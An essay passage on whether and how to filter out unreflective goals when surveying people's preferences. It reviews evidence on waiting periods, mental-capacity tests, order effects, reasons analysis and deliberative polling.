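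ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* summarises one such comparison, in which Arnold and Priestley found that waiting periods reduce gun suicides by about 5 per cent and all suicides by 2 per cent. The effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period, possibly because some people who live closer drive across the border to buy guns. Guns account for a little over half of American suicides, so a 5 per cent fall in gun suicides would by itself reduce the total by nearly 3 per cent. The actual fall of 2 per cent suggests that most of the people whom waiting periods kept from using a gun didn't use another method either.

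In *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.*, Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026) estimate a larger fall in gun suicides of 12 per cent, or 0.92 deaths per 100,000 people. They also report a 37 per cent fall among white people. The two figures are hard to reconcile because white people account for most gun suicides in the United States, so I trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

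Reviewers at the research organisation RAND similarly found moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce both gun suicides and total homicides, according to Arnold Ventures' *Amid shifting legal and political landscapes a new report highlights the latest*. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* compared six kinds of gun law and found that the estimated effects of individual policies were generally small and very uncertain.

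Some intentions to kill oneself, and perhaps some to kill other people, seem to pass within days, which supports the idea that a wait can separate brief wishes from lasting ones. But a gun law only delays an action, and nobody in these studies asked the buyers what they thought of their earlier intentions.

The main difficulty for a survey of goals is deciding how long to wait. Five days would be long enough for Nora but not for the opera man. Two months might outlast his episode, but by then some sensible goals would have expired, such as a woman's wish to have the road open in time for her daughter's wedding. Walter, who has felt the same way since the spring, would still pass after any practical wait, and so would Irene and Gerard.

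### Asking more than once

A stricter version is to ask people several times and count only the goals they keep stating. If Nora has a goal on a proportion $p$ of days, and the organisers ask her on $k$ days when her moods are unrelated, the chance that she states it every time is

$$p^k.$$

If she has a goal nine days out of ten, the probability that all five answers match is $0.9^5\approx 0.59$, so the rule would drop the goal about 41 per cent of the time. If the organisers allow one mismatch, the goal passes about 92 per cent of the time, but a goal she has only every other day now passes 19 per cent of the time, up from 3 per cent. The organisers have to decide which mistake is worse, since the formula gives only the probability of each.

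A person's moods on nearby days tend to be similar. If the organisers interviewed the opera man five times in one week, he would be as keen on his opera on Friday as on Monday. To see his enthusiasm change, they would have to spread the interviews over a longer period than his episode. For Walter, they might need a year or more.

Asking people about their goals can also change their answers. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a paper on how AI systems shape what people want, reviews evidence that people often construct preferences while answering a question. For example, people like a medical treatment better when they are told its survival rate than when they are told its death rate, although the two figures are equivalent. Answers also depend on the order of the questions and on whether people choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. After choosing something,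 people often come to value it more, especially if their first preference was weak. Someone who gives an interviewer the same answer five times may therefore have had a stable goal all along, or may have become attached to the first answer. Researchers could check by interviewing some people only at the beginning and end of the period and comparing them with people interviewed every time.

### Approving of one's own desires

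The organisers could also ask people whether they approve of what they want, for example by asking whether they would take a harmless pill that removed the desire. In the morning, Nora would take the pill for any remaining wish to ruin her rival. The addict who wants to quit would take it for his craving. Irene would refuse it, because she thinks she ought to be angry.

But at nine in the evening Nora might refuse the pill too. The organisers would then need to know whether her approval of her anger was reflective. They could ask whether she approves of that approval, but if her fury affects this second answer, it may affect a third as well. Frankfurt stopped this regress with a decisive commitment, but an angry person can make one. Watson relied on a cool moment, which is what the organisers are trying to define.

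Medical ethicists have a related dispute about whether doctors should check that a patient's decision is *authentic*, meaning truly the patient's own. Ahlin (2017), in *The impossibility of reliably determining the authenticity of desires*, imagines Anna, a ballet dancer who has given up relationships and moved across the country for her career. After injuring her leg, she refuses a minor operation that would remove the risk of amputation. She understands the facts, has no disorder that could explain her refusal, and is under no pressure. Her doctor thinks the decision is out of character and wonders whether to overrule it.

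Ahlin argues that no available theory of authenticity would give the doctor a reliable test. On some theories, a desire is authentic if Anna would endorse it after learning exactly why she has it, but nobody can observe what she would do in an imaginary state of mind. If the theory refers to a real state, the doctor has to establish that Anna has reached that state and not some other one. The organisers have the same problem with Nora.

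According to other theories, a desire is authentic if the person controlled the process that formed it. To apply one of these theories, the doctor would need a detailed biography of Anna, a psychological analysis, and probably interviews with people who knew her when the desire first appeared. Anna would have to consent to all of this.

A third approach is to ask whether the desire fits with the rest of what Anna wants. The doctor could never finish listing Anna's desires, and even a complete list would show only that two of them conflict. Perhaps Anna never truly wanted to dance, and her refusal is her first authentic decision in years. Ahlin compares her to a woman who surprises her family and friends by revealing that she is gay. The new desire doesn't fit the old pattern, but hardly anyone would now conclude that it is false. Ahlin says the truth about which desire to discard can't be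 discovered and has to be decided.

His argument covers only theories that ignore the content of desires, and he accepts that other theories might do better. He also thinks a surprising choice can be a good reason to check that the patient has understood the situation. Similarly, the organisers could ask again when they get an unusual answer, without throwing it out.

### Mental capacity

Courts and hospitals already use a test of whether someone can make their own decisions. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act requires a person to be able to understand the relevant information, retain it for long enough, use it in making the decision, and communicate the result. If the person can do all four, Gough explains, others must respect the decision however unwise it looks. As written, this test comes closer than any other candidate to containing no hidden judgment about goals.

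Researchers often assess decision-making capacity with a structured interview called the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment. It covers understanding, reasoning, expressing a choice, and *appreciation*, which means accepting that the information applies to oneself. A depressed man may be able to repeat that a drug helps most patients and still be certain that nothing could help him. Different interviewers can score the same patient consistently, and their agreement was excellent in *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment*. But the scores lie on a scale, while the final judgment of capacity is yes or no. Hindmarch, Hotopf and Owen (2013) say in *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* that this judgment is therefore partly about values.

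The results look clear for mania. *Mental capacity to make decisions on treatment in people admitted to psychiatric hospitals* (Owen, Richardson and colleagues, 2008) studied consecutive admissions to wards in London. According to NEJM Clinician, 60 per cent of the 338 patients lacked the capacity to make treatment decisions, as did 97 per cent of those with mania. People with mania often regain capacity in about a month, but recovery is usually gradual, so it can be hard to say exactly when, according to *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*.

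These figures are about treatment, but capacity depends on the decision. The opera man would probably fail an interview about medication because he doesn't believe he is ill, yet he may still understand his lease. Martin and colleagues found no general collapse of reasoning in the 12 people they interviewed, one of whom was planning to pay for a television licence that week. But the interviewees couldn't apply their bad experiences of mania to the future, and almost all of them expected no further episodes. A general test of reasoning might miss this problem in the opera man, so an assessor would have to ask him what happens if nobody buys a ticket.

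Depression is much less clear. Hindmarch and colleagues reviewed 17 publications and found that estimates of incapacity varied widely with the severity of the illness and the method of assessment. In one study, doctors using unstructured judgment considered one of 35 depressed inpatients unable to consent to drug treatment. In another, which used the structured interview, 31 per cent of 67 depressed inpatients lacked capacity. In *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients*, a study of hospital records, the figure was 53 per cent for depression and neurotic disorders. That figure is probably too high, because staff had recorded an assessment for only 6.5 per cent of these admissions and presumably assessed the patients they had doubts about.

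A reflective frame of mind is hard to measure partly because depressed people can give good reasons for what they want. Hindmarch and colleagues describe John Smith, a man with severe depression and a treatable lung disease. He refused treatment and died without anyone having tried to treat his depression. They quote two psychiatrists who warn that depression can look like "just the way I would think if it happened to me".

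A person may also appreciate the risks and not care about them. Elliott, one of the ethicists in the review, argues that someone with too little concern for their own welfare can't be accountable for deciding to take part in research. This may best describe what is wrong with Walter's wish. But requiring people to care about themselves puts a condition on their goals. It would also raise doubts about a healthy woman who calmly risks her life for a stranger.

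Gough thinks capacity law should add a condition he calls *non-tyranny*, which requires that a person be able to resist the influence of any single emotion, desire or value on the decision. Being unable to resist is different from choosing not to. Gough is a vegan who never expects to eat meat, but he could decide to, and a convincing argument that animals don't suffer would change his mind. Someone with anorexia may be unable to choose food even after recognising that starvation could be fatal.

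The official guidance on the Mental Capacity Act already mentions considerations that are too strong for a person to ignore, but this is a different idea. Gough uses the philosopher Jonathan Pugh's example of Sue, who has very mild headaches and learns of an operation that might cure them but has a 90 per cent chance of killing her. She can't ignore that risk, but that doesn't make her decision any worse.

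Non-tyranny would probably exclude the opera man if nothing he learned could make him give up the opera. It might also exclude Gerard or Irene, depending on whether they could change their minds. Gough admits that this is hard to assess. Questionnaires can measure how well people regulate their emotions in general, but not whether Irene could let go of one particular anger. Four years of staying angry would look the same whether she was unable to let go or unwilling to.

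### The Cognitive Reflection Test

The Cognitive Reflection Test, which the psychologist Shane Frederick introduced in 2005, has the most promising name but is probably the least useful test. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the test-taker must work out the price of the ball. Most people first think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. The original test has three questions, each with a tempting wrong answer, so a high score suggests that someone checks their first thought.

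The test is easy to score, and people's scores stay fairly stable over time. That stability is a drawback here, because a reflection filter is supposed to distinguish Nora's frame of mind in the evening from her frame of mind in the morning. She could probably work out the price of the ball both times or neither time. The score also reflects mathematical skill, and the questions have nothing to do with what anyone wants, so Gerard might get all three right.

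About a third of the people Frederick tested got none of the questions right, and only 17 per cent got all three. A filter that required a perfect score would therefore exclude most people whatever their frame of mind. Organisers could instead compare each person's score with their usual score, but people remember the answers, so the organisers would need a large supply of new questions.

### Why calm people may not be reflective

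The table shows how each test would probably treat the four people's goals, assuming a two-week wait and five interviews a week apart.

| Test | Walter (depressed) | The opera man (manic) | Irene (angry) | Gerard (fanatical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low arousal while stating the goal | Counts | Left out | Probably left out | Counts |
| Waiting period | Counts | Counts unless the episode ends first | Counts | Counts |
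| Same answer at every interview | Counts | Counts if the episode lasts | Counts | Counts |
| Approval of the desire | Depends on whether he disowns it | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Mental capacity | Uncertain | Probably left out | Counts | Counts |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | Depends on his score | Depends on his score | Depends on her score | Depends on his score |

The low-arousal test does worst, since it excludes Irene and includes Gerard. A capacity test is the only one likely to exclude the opera man and include Irene, but it's unclear whether Walter would pass it. Combining the tests wouldn't help much. Requiring people to pass all of them would exclude Irene, who fails the arousal test, and requiring them to pass only one would include everybody.

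A person can be calm without being reflective, and the reverse. Calm describes how activated a person is. To be reflective, a person has to have considered the alternatives and the consequences, and be able to change their mind if they learn something important. Walter is calm partly because he has stopped looking for alternatives. Hindmarch and colleagues report Jodi Halpern's argument that some depressed people are so certain about their future that they only appear to deliberate. Irene's anger, by contrast, may be the reason she keeps reading the inquest reports.

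A natural test, then, is whether people respond to evidence. Martin and colleagues retell a case from 1923 in which the psychiatrist Eugène Minkowski lived for two months with a severely depressed patient. Every day the man insisted that he would be executed that night. Minkowski hoped that a few uneventful mornings would change his mind, but they never did. One could test the opera man similarly by asking him to predict this week's ticket sales, showing him the real figure, and then asking him to predict next week's. This test wouldn't require anyone to judge whether staging an opera is a worthwhile goal.

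But a test like this measures how people handle facts, and false beliefs can be corrected without excluding anyone's goals. It is harder to test whether people respond to evidence about the goals themselves. If Irene learned that somebody else had locked the exits, she would stop wanting the owner in prison. But suppose a counsellor tells her that forgiveness would make her happier, and she is unmoved. She may be failing to respond to a good reason, or she may think it isn't a good reason. To tell which, an assessor would need a view about how much her happiness matters compared with justice for her brother.

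### Abstract and concrete thinking

A person can have different goals in two states of mind, even if both are calm and well informed. According to *construal level theory*, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, people tend to think abstractly about distant things and concretely about close ones. The distance can be temporal, spatial or social, and unlikely events seem more distant than likely ones. Oesterheld reviews the theory in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* to work out which values faraway civilisations should respect in one another. As an example, he says that many people who support legalising cannabis would be uncomfortable if their own daughter started smoking it regularly.

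Nora's answers could vary in the same way. She may say that everyone deserves a second chance when a survey asks how her country should treat traders who lie about competitors, but if it asks about the man whose stall she can see from her window, she may want him gone. She could be calm both times, so the organisers can't rely on a test of arousal to choose between her answers.

Abstract thinking is arguably reflective. Oesterheld cites experiments in which people who thought abstractly gave more weight to their values, and less to social pressure and lapses of self-control. They paid more attention to whether an outcome was desirable than to whether it was feasible. There is also some evidence that abstract thinking makes it easier to take the perspective of people with opposing interests.

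However, abstract thinking also goes with overconfidence and the illusion of understanding how something works. Some of the experiments may only show that people are more hypocritical when they think abstractly, since it is easy to be generous to liars in general. Someone who pictures a particular case may notice drawbacks that a principle leaves out. People also tend to care less about things that seem far away.

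Moral philosophers use both kinds of thinking. Peter Singer asks people to imagine a child drowning in front of them, to persuade them that they should also help distant children. Rawls asks people to choose rules for a society without knowing what place they will have in it. Oesterheld finds both kinds of argument useful and concludes that neither way of thinking is always better. He adds that many people may not want the difference between their near and far values removed.

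This is awkward for a reflection filter because every question is more or less abstract, so the organisers have to choose how abstract to make theirs, even if they ask people in a calm moment. They could ask both kinds of question and show people where their answers conflict, but some people would probably still give conflicting answers.

### Disliking a goal and calling it unreflective

Gerard's neighbours will be tempted to say that nobody could think properly about children losing their parents and still want what he wants. If they are allowed to reason that way, the filter will exclude whatever they find unacceptable. People who idealize others' preferences face the same temptation. In Oesterheld's example, a mother concludes that everyone would care most about her son if they spent as much time with him as she has. Irene's supporters call her behaviour over four years steadfast, while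 the owner's lawyers call the same behaviour obsessive.

The way psychiatrists recognise mania already involves some of this circularity. Foolish investments are among the symptoms in the American diagnostic manual, so the opera man's plan is part of the evidence for the manic state that would disqualify it. If the opera sold out, the plan would look less like a symptom. Psychiatrists also have evidence that doesn't depend on his goals, such as how little he sleeps and how fast he talks, and it would be safer to rely mainly on that.

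Gough describes the same risk in capacity assessments. An assessor may decide that a woman with anorexia can't resist the desire not to eat, and use her choice not to eat as evidence. Gough cites Boyle's argument that there is no recorded legal case in which a person with anorexia who refused treatment was found to have capacity. Yet clinicians and courts generally find that people dependent on alcohol have capacity. People with emotionally unstable personality disorder have reported going to hospital for help with overwhelming suicidal urges and being turned away because staff judged them capable of deciding whether to kill themselves. Gough thinks the law is vague enough to let assessors reach the result they already favour.

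He also reports a suspicion that assessors more often find incapacity in people whose cultural background gives them unfamiliar values, though he says nobody has studied this properly. In *Prevalence and predictors of mental incapacity in psychiatric inpatients*, 49 of 112 patients lacked capacity, and Black or minority ethnic background was associated with lacking it. Biased assessors could produce that pattern, but so could differences in how ill people were on admission.

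Self-binding directives raise the problem too. Their defenders often say that the directive expresses the patient's authentic desires and the later refusal does not. But *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* points out that these defenders often presume the authentic desires are the beneficial and rational ones.

One response is to make the judgment openly. *A non-ideal authenticity-based conceptualization of personal autonomy* proposes calling a desire inauthentic only if a medical condition may lead the person to hurt themselves or others, and the desire both comes from something alien to the person and departs from how they have lived. This would cover a man of 40 who suddenly developed a sexual interest in children, but not a woman of 90 who took up a new way of life. The rule is reasonable, and it explicitly uses harm as a criterion. But it is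 partly a rule about the content of goals, so anyone who adopts it for a survey has given up on defining a reflective state without judging what people want.

Organisers who still want a neutral test could hide the goals from the assessors, for example by removing every mention of the opera from the man's record but leaving in his hours of sleep, his speed of speech and the accuracy of his predictions. That might work for him, but Walter's goal is hard to separate from the evidence, because his hopelessness about the future is both a symptom and his reason for refusing care. The assessors could at least ask themselves whether they would reach the same verdict if Walter wanted the opposite. Hardly anyone would question his state of mind if he were just as depressed but asked for treatment.

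## Does thinking things over improve preferences or only change them?

Suppose the organisers have a good test for whether Nora has thought something over. On Friday she wants her rival to lose his market stall for good. She thinks about it all weekend, and by Monday she wants him to lose it for a year. A reflection filter would count Monday's wish. That makes sense only if Monday's wish is better than Friday's in some respect, since otherwise the filter just swaps one wish for another.

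The organisers can't settle this by asking whether a year is the right punishment, because then they would be judging Nora's goal. But they could use three standards that depend on Nora. The first is *consistency*, or whether her wishes fit together better or break fewer of the rules she accepts after she thinks things over. The second is *later satisfaction*, or how happy she is with the outcome once she has lived with it. The third is *endorsement*, or whether she sides with the later wish when she looks at both and knows how she came to have them.

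Reflection can improve preferences by one standard, such as consistency, but not by another, such as happiness. A woman who is furious with one brother for missing their mother's funeral may remember that her other brother missed it too. She can become consistent by being furious with both, but that probably won't make her any happier.

### Choices that break people's own rules

Economists have known for decades that people's choices often break rules that most people find reasonable. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, noticed he had done this, reversed his preference, and wrote in 1954 that he had corrected an error. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether other people also see such choices as errors.

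In one experiment, 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, considered six rules from the theory of rational choice. One was transitivity, which requires someone who picks A over B and B over C to pick A over C. Another, which I will call the menu rule, requires someone who would pick A from a menu of A, B and C to still pick A when C is removed. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it choose between gambles for them or to choose for themselves. Their pay could depend on the answer, so they had a reason to accept only rules they trusted.

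The students accepted the rules about 85 per cent of the time. To check that the students weren't just agreeing with everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered them the opposite of each rule, such as picking C over A after preferring A to B and B to C. The students accepted these opposites only about 10 per cent of the time.

The students then chose between gambles designed to make them break the rules. One set offered a 20 per cent chance of $10, a 40 per cent chance of $6, or a 20 per cent chance of $7. The $7 gamble is clearly worse than the $10 gamble, but it can make the $10 gamble look good by comparison. A student might pick the $10 gamble from all three but the $6 gamble when the $7 one is removed, which breaks the menu rule. Students who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as students who hadn't.

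Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed the students each case where their choices broke a rule they had accepted. The students could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or do neither.

| What the students did | Clashes with a rule (468) | Clashes with an opposite rule (124) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the clash in place | 37% | 33% |

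These results bear on endorsement as well as consistency, because the students saw both sides of each conflict and decided for themselves which to give up. They are the best evidence here that reflection can do more than replace one preference with another. But the students endorsed their revised choices immediately, and nobody asked a month later whether they still preferred them.

A reanalysis only partly supports the finding. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reproduced the original results from the same data, then analysed each rule separately. Students changed their choices to fit the rule significantly more often than to fit its opposite for only two of the six rules, transitivity and the menu rule. Some of the other comparisons were too small to be informative; one included only seven clashes with the opposite rule.

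The evidence against the rule called independence is stronger. Under this rule, if you prefer A to B, you should prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. When Nielsen and Rehbeck tested it online with 500 people, participants changed their choices in 31 per cent of cases where those choices broke the rule and 31 per cent of cases where they broke its opposite. Bayle and colleagues also cite recent experiments by Humphrey and Kruse, in which people kept breaking the rule after hearing Savage's arguments for it.

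Bayle and colleagues then tested the menu rule on 451 new participants online. The effect appeared again but was much smaller. On average, people changed 21 per cent of their violations to fit the rule, compared with 7 per cent for its opposite. Many also seem to have accepted rules without much thought, since 78 per cent accepted the menu rule and 51 per cent accepted its opposite, which means at least 29 per cent accepted both.

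The online study of independence gives no sign that more reflective people are more likely to side with the rules. Participants with below-average scores on cognitive reflection questions changed their choices in 36 per cent of clashes and dropped the rule in 17 per cent. Those with above-average scores changed their choices about as often as they dropped the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck treat this result as only suggestive.

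People may also fail to see a clash even when someone explains it. The most popular rule in the laboratory was to choose whichever gamble gives a better chance of winning more than any given amount. Ninety per cent of the students accepted it, but they changed their choices in only 29 per cent of the clashes. Bayle and colleagues suspect that rules about combining probabilities are too hard to apply. If so, leaving a clash in place doesn't always mean that someone has considered it and is content.

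Organisers could still show Nora where her wishes conflict and let her decide what to change, but they would have to explain the conflict carefully. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) points out that experiments of this kind involve some education or "preaching", and that people may adopt a rule partly because an expert has just presented it to them.

### The order in which people consider things

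If reflection leads people to a settled view, the order in which they consider cases shouldn't matter much. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of imaginary cases swayed professional philosophers about as much as it swayed other people, even though philosophers should be especially good at reaching settled views.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave reflection a better chance to improve people's judgments in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. They asked 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects to judge versions of the trolley problem, a puzzle about whether to kill one person to save five. In the switch case, you can divert a runaway boxcar from five people onto a track where it will kill one. In the push case, you can stop it by shoving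 a hiker in front of it. For some participants, a trapdoor replaced the push.

Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Flipping the switch scored 3.2 on average when people saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second. Among those who saw the switch case first, 24 per cent rated the two actions the same, compared with 45 per cent of those who saw the push case first.

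Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half of the participants to reflect by considering arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others on the first case (a median of 98 seconds against 49) and were less likely to rate the two actions in a pair the same (39 per cent against 54 per cent). So reflecting changed people's judgments, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that the instructions reduced the influence of order.

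Expertise didn't reduce the effect of order either. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent rated the pair the same when the switch came first and 56 per cent when it came second. The shift among the other philosophers was smaller, from 42 to 52 per cent, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion were no less affected.

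The participants also chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease would kill 800 people unless somebody acted. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Philosophers chose the gamble 79 per cent of the time when told how many would die, but only 32 per cent when told how many would be saved. Other academics did much the same (83 and 43 per cent).

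Some of this might be reasonable, since people may take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the certain option more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that the wording should then have affected choices about the second disaster people considered just as much, but its effect there was weaker.

The study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting even a small difference between philosophers and other academics, and it replicated the main result from 2012 with people from different departments. In 2012, the order of the cases also affected whether philosophers later accepted a general principle about using one person's death as a means to save others. This study detected no such effect, so philosophers' principles may be steadier than their judgments of cases.

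A minute or two is little time to reflect, and judging a case about an imaginary boxcar differs from choosing a goal for one's own life. Still, order could easily matter for Nora. If she thinks about her rival's children before the rumour, she may settle on a year, and if she thinks about them afterwards, she may settle on two. Organisers could randomise the order to avoid pushing everybody in the same direction, but each person's answer would still depend partly on luck. They could also tell people about the effect and let them revise their answers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman assume that philosophers wouldn't want order to influence them, but they didn't show participants how they might have answered in the other order, so the study measures how consistent the answers are without settling whether participants would endorse them.

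### Liking the choice later

People often don't know why they like something. When asked to reflect by explaining their reasons, they may come up with ones that are easy to put into words and then adjust their preference to match.

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues tested this on 43 female students at the University of Virginia in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993). The students looked at five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh, two photographs of cats with captions, and a cartoon of animals in a balloon. About half wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their choice of university subject and their career plans. Each student then picked a poster to take home, without the experimenter watching.

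Of the 21 who hadn't analysed their reasons, 20 took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. About three and a half weeks later, an experimenter who didn't know which group anyone was in telephoned the participants and reached 40. She asked whether they still had their poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much money they would sell it for. Those who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied, by about half a unit on a standardised scale.

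Yet the students who analysed their reasons had liked their chosen posters as much as the others did on the day. Asking them then whether they were happy with their choice would probably have revealed no problem. Wilson and colleagues think that the features the students had put into words stopped mattering to them after a while, and their original taste came back. Regret about choosing the cats can't be the only explanation, because students who analysed their reasons and took a painting were also less satisfied on average than the others who took one. With so few people, though, comparisons within the groups are weak evidence.

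The poster study followed a more famous experiment with jam. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with the ratings of trained tasters. The correlation was 0.55 for students who hadn't analysed their reasons and 0.11 for those who had, according to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. In a second study, 243 students chose university courses. Analysing reasons again moved people away from expert opinion, and evaluating every feature of every course did too, apparently because it made the courses look more alike.

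Agreement with experts is a poor standard for preferences, as Wilson and colleagues acknowledge. If you like a jam that professional tasters dislike, you haven't made a mistake. The poster study is more useful because it judges choices by people's own satisfaction.

The jam study may also have tested memory. Most of the students tasted all five jams before writing about any of them, so they may have forgotten what the early ones were like. Five people in a preliminary version wrote their reasons straight after each jam, and they agreed with the experts more closely. Five people are too few to show that the timing mattered, but their results suggest it did.

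The experiments with jam, courses and posters had similar results, but they come from overlapping groups of researchers and are not independent replications. Their findings are also easy to confuse with a different claim, that people choose better after a distraction than after deliberating. *The unconscious thought advantage* (Nieuwenstein and van Rijn, 2012) reports several failures to replicate that effect. In a Dutch experiment with almost 400 participants, described in The MIT Press Reader, about 60 per cent chose the best option regardless of how they had spent the time. These failures remove one reason to think that deliberation is usually harmful, but they don't refute the poster study, because its comparison group wasn't trying to decide unconsciously.

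Analysing reasons may do the most harm when people know little about the subject. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which analysing reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics, but not of those who knew a lot. Nora could probably explain why she wants a new oven without then choosing the wrong one. But if a survey asks her to justify her views on prison sentences, her answer may depend more on which arguments she finds easy to express.

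### Talking it over with other people

The jam tasters reflected alone and learned nothing new, whereas people in a *deliberative poll* get information and meet others who disagree with them. The political scientist James Fishkin proposed this method in 1988. The organisers survey a random sample of people, send them balanced briefing material, and bring them together for a weekend of moderated discussion in which they question competing experts. Then the organisers repeat the survey.

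People's answers often change substantially when they think things over. In a 1994 British poll on crime with about 300 participants, the share who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57 to 38 per cent. In a series of polls for electricity companies in Texas in the late 1990s, the share willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 per cent. The British question was about a belief, so someone could change their answer and still want criminals to suffer. The Texas question was closer to a preference, though new beliefs about energy may explain much of that change too.

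One of the best-controlled examples is *America in One Room*, which brought together more than 500 registered voters for a long weekend in 2019 to discuss five national issues. A comparison group answered the same survey questions without attending. On many of the most divisive proposals, attendees' views moved closer to those of the other party's supporters, and attendees came to dislike those supporters less.

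Organisers have run more than a hundred deliberative polls in dozens of countries, and there is little doubt that the polls change opinions. It is harder to say whether they improve them, because participants get facts, arguments, new acquaintances and a weekend away from home all at once, and the organisers decide what counts as a balanced briefing. The polls provide some evidence about which opinions people endorse, since participants know much more when they answer the second time. The evidence would be better if organisers showed people their first answers and asked which ones should count. The second questionnaire comes at the end of the weekend, so it can't measure whether people are satisfied later.

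Deliberation may also make preferences easier to combine. Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean reported in 2013 that it brings people closer to agreeing on what a disagreement is about. For example, they may all come to rank tax proposals on a scale from low to high, each liking a proposal less the further it is from their favourite. If everyone's preferences have this form, majority voting can't produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This consistency is a property of the group rather than of any one member. The effect was stronger on less prominent issues, and people didn't generally agree more about which option was best.

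A chatbot can also prompt reflection. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that asks people about their values and then predicts how they would judge an AI agent's behaviour. It suggests what a person might be paying attention to and what else they could consider, then asks them to respond. In one study, 21 people decided whether an agent picking apples in a simple game was being respectful. In another, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do in an emergency. The system's predictions were 9 to 12 per cent more accurate than those of a version without the reflective conversation.

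But the participants talked with the system before they gave the judgments it had to predict. The result therefore shows that the conversation helped the system learn what people thought afterwards, not whether the conversation had improved their judgments.

### Is there a rational agent inside?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden call correcting people's mistaken choices *preference purification*. This seems to assume that people have an inner rational agent, and critics of that idea say psychologists have found no such agent.

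Suppose a customer in Nora's bakery buys a bun when the buns are next to the till and an apple when the apples are. (Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made a cafeteria version famous.) An economist who wants to know what he really prefers might ask what he would choose with perfect attention, information and self-control. But he may know what buns and apples are like, and simply want whichever one he sees first. If so, he hasn't made a mistake, and imagining him without mistakes won't reveal whether he prefers buns.

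The best reply is to keep correcting mistakes but drop the assumption of an inner agent. A choice is a mistake if it fails to serve something the person cares about and they would see this if someone pointed it out. The students who changed their choices after noticing that they had broken the menu rule supplied the standard themselves, so nobody had to assume that they already had a complete and consistent ranking of every gamble.

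On this view, a person's real preferences may also depend on the circumstances. The smell of a bun may be as good a reason for the customer to want it as cold weather is for wanting soup. A defender of considered preferences can accept this and correct only what the customer himself would call a mistake, such as buying an almond bun when he is allergic to almonds.

*A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* answers the objection about inner rational agents along with four others. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden accept in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), their reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise. Their objection is therefore most damaging to economists who expect purification to produce one consistent ranking for everybody.

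A reflection filter doesn't need such a ranking, because CAV looks for consistency only in the combined set. If Nora thinks hard about how much punishment a lie deserves and still gives two answers, the organisers can record both, but they can't claim that more reflection would reveal the true one.

The reply also leaves it unclear why some students changed their choices. They may have discovered which gamble they had wanted all along, or they may have wanted to be consistent once somebody showed them that they weren't. Nielsen and Rehbeck don't settle the question. The difference may not matter for endorsement, since a new preference can be as much one's own as an old one. It matters more for anyone who claims that the original choice misrepresented what the student wanted at the time.

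### Kornblith's doubt

The philosopher Hilary Kornblith argues in *On Reflection* (2012) that other philosophers expect too much of reflection. We check our unreflective beliefs because they may be wrong, but we check them with the same mind that formed them, so we have the same reason to check our reflection.

Kornblith concludes that reflection has no special authority, and that we have to find out by experiment whether it makes people more reliable. He draws on research that suggests it often doesn't. In a study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. They said they had chosen it for its quality, and nearly all of them denied that its position had influenced them. Further reflection on their reasons might only have made them more confident.

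Kornblith writes mainly about beliefs, which can be true or false. To judge whether reflection is reliable for preferences, we need one of the three standards. The poster study supports him on later satisfaction, since the students who chose without analysing their reasons were happier weeks later. The evidence on consistency is mixed, because people sometimes fix an inconsistency when they see it, but the order of the questions affects even philosophers' answers after a minute of careful thought.

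A defender of reflection can answer that these experiments test different activities. Explaining a preference is different from learning a new fact, noticing a contradiction, or listening to someone who would be harmed. The last three give people something they didn't have before, whereas explaining a preference may only produce a justification. Organisers who want Nora to reflect on her rival's stall would therefore do better to tell her what he earns from it, or let her hear from his family, than to ask her for a page on why he deserves to lose it, since she could probably write that on Friday night.

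## Is it fairer to exclude unreflective goals or to give them less weight?

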